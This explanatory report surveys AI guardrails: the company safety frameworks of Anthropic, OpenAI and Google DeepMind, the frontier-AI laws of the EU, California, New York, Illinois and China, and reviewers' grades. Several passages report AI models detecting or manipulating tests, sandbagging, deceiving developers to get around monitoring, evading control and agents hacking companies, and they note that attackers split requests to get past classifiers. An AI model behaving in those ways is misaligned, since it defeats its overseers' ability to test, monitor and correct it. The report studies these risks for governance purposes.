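# AI guardrails set by companies, industry bodies and governments, and the evidence on whether they prevent catastrophic harm

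## What AI guardrails are, who sets them and what harm they are meant to prevent

AI guardrails are measures meant to keep an artificial intelligence system from causing harm. The term covers laws, company procedures and software. When the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law in July 2026, he spoke of "setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the refusals that training builds into a model. "Safeguard" is a narrower term for a technical guardrail on a particular model, such as trained refusals, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or limits on who may use the model.

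AI companies build the safeguards and decide when a model is ready for release. Since September 2023 they have also published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers each company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Industry bodies, such as trade associations and standards organisations, write shared guidance and pass information between firms. Governments make laws and can punish those who break them. Much of this system is still voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that only a small number of jurisdictions are making these practices legal requirements.

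Most of the rules concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Laws in California, New York and Illinois define them more precisely, as models whose developers used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train them, including later rounds of training. The heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Computing power is a rough measure of ability, because a small model can learn with relatively little of it by imitating the answers of a large one. New York's original law covered some models made this way until an amendment removed them. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

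An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. Researchers and poorer institutions benefit a good deal from this, but nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

### How the law measures a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, contains the measure that other US states have since adopted. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done one of three things:

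- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, had a person done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York first set its threshold at 100 people but lowered it to California's figure in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as nearly identical to both. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the same threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) points out that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would apparently fall below it.

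The conditions attached to the numerical thresholds probably matter more than the numbers. The definition does not cover bias, misinformation or breaches of privacy, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. It also excludes information already available in similar form from sources other than AI models, and the lawful activity of the federal government. Some large disasters seem to fall outside it. If an AI system running a chemical plant made an honest mistake and killed hundreds of people, it would not have built a weapon, committed any of the listed crimes or evaded anyone's control. An attack might also fail to meet the second condition if a hacker personally directed the model through each step, because a human would have overseen the conduct throughout.

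California also requires developers to report less severe incidents. Its "critical safety incidents" include any loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, with no 50-person minimum, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt.

### The routes to mass death

Company frameworks treat biological and chemical weapons more uniformly than any other danger. The concern is uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI system than with other available tools. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop such weapons. They also say it is hard to know how far material obstacles, such as obtaining equipment and ingredients, would still stop an attacker who had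 good advice.

How much risk a model appears to add depends heavily on which other tools it is compared with. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. If each new model were compared only with last year's models, each increase in risk could look small even as the total increase became large.

Cyberattacks harm people less directly, by disabling power, transport or other vital systems. They could pass the $1 billion mark in damage without killing anyone. AI systems already have much of the necessary skill. In one competition, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the review by Bengio and colleagues. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

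Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot stop. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities this would require, though those abilities were improving. That judgement has dated quickly. By October 2026, TechSpot was referring to numerous incidents of AI agents "going rogue" and hacking other companies. Such incidents are far less serious than mass death, but they make loss of control a less hypothetical route to it.

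Other deaths connected with AI do not fit this pattern. Suicides linked to chatbots are separate incidents, so even a thousand of them would not meet the statutory definition of a catastrophic risk. Military use can kill many people at once, but the user intends to apply force, and California's definition exempts the US government's lawful activity. A guardrail that works well against one of these kinds of death might do nothing to prevent another.

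### Where a guardrail can act

Suppose a person with some laboratory training asks an AI model for help making a dangerous pathogen. The first chance to stop them comes during the model's training, months before the request. The developer can leave hazardous virology papers out of the training data, so that the model never learns their contents, and can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data was ten times more effective at resisting later tampering than defences added after training, though filtering may also weaken some useful abilities.

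Specialists then test how much the model would help such a person, and red-teamers (people with permission to attack the system) look for ways past its refusals. Reliable testing has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

The company then decides whether to release the model. Under most safety frameworks, this decision depends on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or halt. The company separately decides how to provide access. It may open the model to everyone, reserve its riskier abilities for vetted users, or publish the weights. It must also protect unpublished weights from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

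Once the would-be attacker is using the model, the company can monitor his conversations as they happen. Smaller AI systems called safety classifiers read requests and answers and can block an exchange, and staff can close an account that shows a suspicious pattern. He may try to hide the pattern by splitting his project into harmless-looking questions across several conversations. Even if he gets good answers, he still needs materials. Order screening by firms that make synthetic DNA is a guardrail outside the AI industry that can catch him at this stage.

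If all this fails, the developer can suspend users, repair or withdraw the model, and warn the authorities. Penalties come last, and since a fine cannot undo an outbreak, it can prevent harm only by changing what developers do beforehand. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers its law singles out, and it applies to breaches of the law's own duties rather than to the deaths themselves.

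| Point | Companies | Industry bodies | Governments (laws of California, New York and Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Filter data; train refusals | Little role | Set the computing threshold for coverage |
| Testing before release | Measure dangerous abilities; red-team | Publish testing guidance | Require summaries of results; Illinois adds yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Decision to release | Decide under their own frameworks | Little role | Require a public report, but set no safety standard for release |
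| Access | Choose users; protect weights | Publish security guidance | Require an account of how developers secure weights |
| Live monitoring | Run classifiers; watch accounts | Share signs of misuse | Little role |
| Incident response | Suspend users; repair or withdraw the model | Pass on warnings | Receive reports, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties afterwards | Little role | Insurers can raise premiums | Fine developers that break the law's duties |

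Companies act at nearly every point before the harm, and these state laws mostly require them to describe what they do at those points. New York's original law also banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but a March 2026 amendment removed the ban. Industry bodies act at the fewest of these points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing international standards for AI risk mainly address systems built for one narrow purpose.

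Developers now place safeguards at several of these points at once, a strategy called defence-in-depth, because any single safeguard can fail. In tests described in the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Layers help most when they fail independently. If three safeguards each independently let through one dangerous request in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same trick defeats all of them, the figure is still one in ten. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows whether the same attack works on several.

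Publishing a model's weights removes several layers of protection at once. Tse and colleagues observe that many risk-management procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use and withdraw a release, none of which is possible with a downloaded copy. They therefore want developers of open-weight models to set more cautious limits before release. They also note that misuse is somewhat limited because few malicious groups have the computing power and expertise to run and alter the largest models. That limit may not last long as smaller models improve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading open-weight models are already less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests.

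### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

No publicly known event has yet met the legal threshold by any of the three routes. The record is too short to support much of a conclusion about whether the guardrails are the reason.

Surgeons face the same difficulty with an operation that has not yet killed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule that if a complication has occurred in none of n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A similar rule applies to years without a catastrophe, if catastrophes occur independently at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−rn). The upper limit for r is the rate at which that chance is 5%, so e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives r = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n.

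Company safety frameworks have existed for little more than three years. Three years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of about one catastrophe a year. Lowering that bound to one every hundred years would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

The bound of one catastrophe a year is a deliberately cautious limit, not a best estimate, and the true rate could be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use all the other information they have rather than rely on such a limit. But three years without a catastrophe barely help to distinguish between the rates that people take seriously. The chance of three such years is 97% if the rate is one catastrophe in a hundred years, and 74% if it is one in ten. If guardrails cut the rate from one in ten years to one in twenty, that chance would rise only from 74% to 86%, so three such years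 are almost as likely without the guardrails as with them.

If anything, assuming a constant rate makes the record look more reassuring than it is. Most of the years without a catastrophe involved weaker models than today's, and both the models and the guardrails keep changing. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench useless rules, while one that waits for conclusive data may get it only when a disaster happens.

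Any judgement about guardrails therefore has to rest on indirect evidence: the texts of the rules, economic theory about who has reason to follow them, experiments on models and their safeguards, companies' conduct, reports of particular cases, the record of other dangerous industries, and forecasts.

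## What company safety frameworks promise, and how reviewers have scored them

In its safety framework, a company promises that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company will add specified safeguards before releasing the model, and sometimes before training it further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow much the same steps. They name a danger and set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse. Staff test new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, or comes so close that staff cannot rule out that it has, the company adds the safeguards tied to that level. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

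Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and is the ninth version since September 2023. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but it was still using the framework in September to rate a new model called Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*.

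### Biological weapons in three frameworks

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI group these with chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind also includes nuclear and radiological weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon | "High": model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | "Tracked": model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
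| Upper threshold | Model replaces a scarce world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could build a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | "Critical": model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | "Critical": model helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Safeguards at the lower threshold | Safety classifiers, vetted access, red-teaming, controls against theft of weights | Misuse safeguards before release; security controls | Safeguards in proportion to the risk |
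| Safeguards at the upper threshold | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | Halt development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | Stronger security for weights; a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function" |

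The companies' thresholds are less comparable than they appear in the table. Google DeepMind's critical level concerns people with low to medium resources, so it is closer to the other companies' lower thresholds than to their upper ones. Its framework has no separate threshold for a model that helps well-equipped experts invent a new pathogen.

The companies' frameworks also cover different levels of harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people could fall below that threshold and still be a catastrophe under California's law. OpenAI covers the gap with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law and which uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Anthropic uses "catastrophic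 risk" to mean such things as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it deals with the statutory definition in separate compliance documents.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also measure uplift against a fixed point in the past, as OpenAI does with its 2021 baseline. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its upper threshold. But when deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind's staff may count it in the model's favour that a rival's public model is just as capable and less well protected, because the release would then add little risk.

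### From a test result to a release

OpenAI turns these descriptions into tests by measuring stand-ins for the dangerous ability and deciding in advance what score would suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold. A low score can help rule out the ability, but a high one does not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also draws on expert red-teaming and outside evaluations before reaching what it calls a "holistic judgment". It treats the abilities it finds as a minimum, since users may later find better ways of drawing them out. In some cases it has treated a model as over the threshold only because it could not show that the model was below it.

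Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company prepares a response plan. If staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It now makes its case in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. They cover its released models and some that it uses only internally.

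The safeguards at Anthropic's lower threshold are the most concrete in the three documents. They include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic also publishes recommendations for all frontier developers, which at the upper threshold go well beyond its own commitments. Even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. That would probably require security near level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which starts from level 2 on the same scale and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It may accept weaker security if similar models elsewhere are no better protected, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh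 the risks.

Under all three frameworks, the people who run the company can approve a release. OpenAI's leaders may reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal oversight role, learn of it afterwards. The board and the trust must approve a release themselves only when the case for it depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. It is harder to tell who decides at Google DeepMind. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives.

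### How the pledges to pause became weaker

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2024, Anthropic described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, and now says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

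An appendix to Anthropic's policy still contains two narrower promises to delay. If the company has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions. Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless. Both cover only models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so a model that crossed only the biological thresholds would trigger neither. Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing protections would still apply to such a model, and the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

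Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful firms set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable for a single company, but every other company can make it too, and if each makes its precautions depend on its rivals', the least careful firm again sets the standard. Anthropic's answer is outside governance of all frontier developers. It also plans to publish a separate framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

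OpenAI's retreat is harder to measure. It used to say it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. Since April 2025 it has allowed the release of a model at its High threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with good enough safeguards might have passed under either rule, so the change may be partly in wording. OpenAI said its models had until then been safe because of their own limitations, and that more capable ones would need reliable safeguards. But it also now allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder.

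In the 2025 text of its framework, OpenAI still promises to halt development at the Critical threshold. That promise was tested in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the threshold for cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. The company said it needed "a broader approach" that went beyond the current framework.

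When METR compared company frameworks, Google DeepMind's and Meta's were among the eight that included conditions for halting development. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that both companies, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause on their own. Google DeepMind's current framework requires safeguards against misuse before a model is released externally, but not before it is used internally or developed further. The company's explanation, similar to Anthropic's, is that some precautions are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

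### What the reviewers measured

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, and researchers scored them against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

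A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among its peers would have scored 54%. Most firms could therefore have roughly tripled their scores by copying one another, but no company had earned the remaining 46%. The researchers allowed that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they found many elements missing or poorly specified and many commitments vague. A reader often could not predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Some current frameworks are still vague in this way. OpenAI says it will "sufficiently minimize" a risk and Google DeepMind says it will reduce it to "an acceptable level", but neither gives a number.

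The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. It uses public material and a survey of the companies, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. Seven academics and governance specialists read the evidence and graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
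| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for avoiding extreme outcomes such as human extinction, its internal monitoring and control of its models, and its support for safety research. It was the industry's weakest area. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts, such as Anthropic's classifiers and Meta's provisions on loss of control, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They criticized the frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, and for leaving it unclear who had the authority to decide.

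The percentages for the twelve frameworks are grades for written policy, so a company could score well and then ignore its own policy. The Future of Life Institute also looks at tests that companies have run and harms that have occurred. Neither assessment shows that a better grade makes a catastrophe less likely, and there is no catastrophe on record to check the grades against.

The results also depend on the weights, which the index leaves to each reviewer. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much one harsh reviewer lowered an average. Anthropic's grades in the six areas average about 2.55 on the index's numerical scale, which is a C+. If existential safety counted for half the total instead of a sixth, the same grades would give 2.05, a C. Some companies may also have received lower grades because they did not return the survey, since the five that did took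 the top five places. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

The institute is not a neutral examiner either. In November 2026 it and its chair, Max Tegmark, publicly criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, a call for a ban that the institute supports, and whether it engaged with the institute's survey. The reviewers, not the institute's staff, assigned the grades, but the institute defined the indicators, and one reviewer leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

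Both exercises ranked Anthropic's framework first. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent results would be, because the institute's four indicators for frameworks match the four headings used to score the twelve companies. The order at the top seems more dependable than the grades, because the same company earned 34% on one scale and a B- on the other, even allowing for the revisions it made in between.

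### The case for flexible thresholds, and the case against

The companies reply that some of the apparent vagueness is deliberate. Anthropic says that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand. An early rule requiring a full assessment every three months led its teams to test frequently instead of improving their methods. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". Google DeepMind says that the science is still developing, so its assessments will often involve some subjective judgement.

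Anthropic's revision of one threshold supports both the companies and their critics. In 2023 Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself and survive independently would need stronger safeguards. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them, and it made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. A rigid rule would have forced the company to spend heavily on safeguards it no longer thought necessary. But a company that found its own threshold inconvenient could give the same explanation, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

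Numerical thresholds can be hard to define. Anthropic has tried to specify when AI is dramatically accelerating AI research. Part of its current test is whether one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. It revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A more modest demand is that companies state how sure they must be that their safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it leaves this out. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ultimately judge. For now, it has committed to an outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for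 automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers can publish their objections but cannot block a release.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from advanced AI, raises the more basic objection that the frameworks imply more confidence than their tests support. Companies promise to act when a model reaches a threshold, but if the tests miss a dangerous ability, a company can follow every step of its procedure and still release the model without the safeguards it needs.

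The companies' own documents give this objection some support. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a safety margin to leave below a threshold. It now warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI assumes that a model has crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. That is a partial answer, and probably a good one for biological weapons, where the main worry is what a model could teach a novice. But it helps only when the staff know they are uncertain, and a model that deliberately did badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, could leave them confident and wrong. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the subjects it still needs to study. It plans to find testing methods that overcome it, or else to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

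## What laws require and what governments can stop

California already requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York will require the same from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties, which a code of practice spells out. These laws turn some of the companies' promises into legal obligations. But of the five sets of rules in the table, only the European and Chinese ones let a regulator keep a model off the market on safety grounds.

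| Rules | Who is covered | What developers must publish, test or report | Who can halt a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations or by designation | Test the most powerful models, reduce their risks and secure them; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European Commission, within the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
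| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework, and a risk summary at release; report incidents within 15 days | Nobody under this law | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Nobody on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
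| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | Publish a risk summary at release; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement; from 2028, publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit | Nobody on safety grounds | As in New York |
| China's generative AI measures, since August 2023 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and register, if the service can sway public opinion; report illegal content and use | Regulators can suspend a service | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law |

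All three US states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against hackers. The EU's AI Office can place a smaller model in the upper group if it considers the model dangerous enough. None of the three American states gives an official that power.

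The difference in thresholds could greatly affect how many models the laws cover. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS infers that the state laws would cover very few models. That is probably an underestimate, since developers often keep their training figures secret. None of the three models is Anthropic's, yet the company has published documents to comply with California's law.

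The Act describes the heavier duties only broadly, and the code of practice supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but has to find another way to show that it does. Signatories promise to have outsiders evaluate their models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. The second exception could apply often, because the field has so few qualified evaluators.

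European rules also cover more kinds of harm. The code includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for even one death, and fifteen for serious harm to property, the environment or even one person's health.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026). Article 93 of the Act lets it ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine, which could reach €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.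 But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it will usually be dealing with one that people already use. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which may be the first large test of its powers.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The law does not set the thresholds or a limit on acceptable risk. A company can be fined for breaking its published framework, but it can change the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not stop a company from weakening a pledge to pause, as several companies have done.

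When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, even if none did. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These internal-use summaries are valuable because a model can be dangerous inside the company for months before the public knows it exists.

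Under California's AI law, incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials will publish only anonymised yearly totals, starting by 1 January 2027. The AI law also protects employees who manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue an employer that retaliates, but only the attorney general can seek the AI law's fines.

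In California and New York, a smaller developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million a year must report critical safety incidents. But the clauses on fines in both states' laws mention only large developers, so these laws set no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report.

New York's final text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The law could therefore become more demanding without another vote. New York dropped the original bill's whistleblower protections, which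 CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

Large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The contents listed in the law are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, which makes the requirement closer to a business registration than a licence. None of this information would help an official judge whether a model was safe. Illinois has a similar requirement.

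Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, says auditors must have demonstrated competence in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. This improves on California's law, under which a company's own account of its compliance may go unchecked. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework, not whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

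The Illinois deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster. CSIS says it is 15 days, but its analysis stops in June 2026, before the governor signed the law.

Legislators considered stronger powers. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Later state bills left that requirement out. California's legislature added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. New York deleted a similar requirement after fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

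*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends this outcome, calling mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for publishing frameworks, which let outsiders compare companies' promises and notice when companies weaken them. It is less helpful when an official finds a framework inadequate but has no power to demand a better one.

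### China

China has binding rules for AI services, although preventing catastrophic harm is not their main purpose. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that stays inside a company. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators have applied this requirement to public chatbots. They can also inspect a service and require its provider to explain where its training data came from.

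Providers that discover illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and tell the authorities. If they find a customer using the service for a crime, they must restrict or cut off that customer and report it. Regulators can suspend a service for serious violations. They have more power over a release than any American state does, but the assessments deal mostly with political content, discrimination, privacy and other harms from chatbot output. The measures set no threshold for help with biological weapons or for loss of control. Regulators who can block a model for its political answers could presumably also block it for its knowledge of pathogens, if someone had tested for that knowledge.

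### The White House's voluntary tests

The US federal government has no comparable law. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House briefly considered requiring a review of such models before release. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, as saying that such models might be released only "after they've been proven safe".

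The executive order of 2 June was much milder. It forbids mandatory licensing or approval, according to another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are to develop classified benchmarks that identify models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers of those models may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The government will also ask to help select partners who get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers have the same tool.

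The secrecy is sensible because a public benchmark could reveal which weaknesses the government worries about, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good. The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would not qualify. The order would not allow the government to delay a release even if the tests found something alarming. But the government has other powers, and ten days later it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, a step the Institute for Law & AI describes as a "de facto licensing regime".

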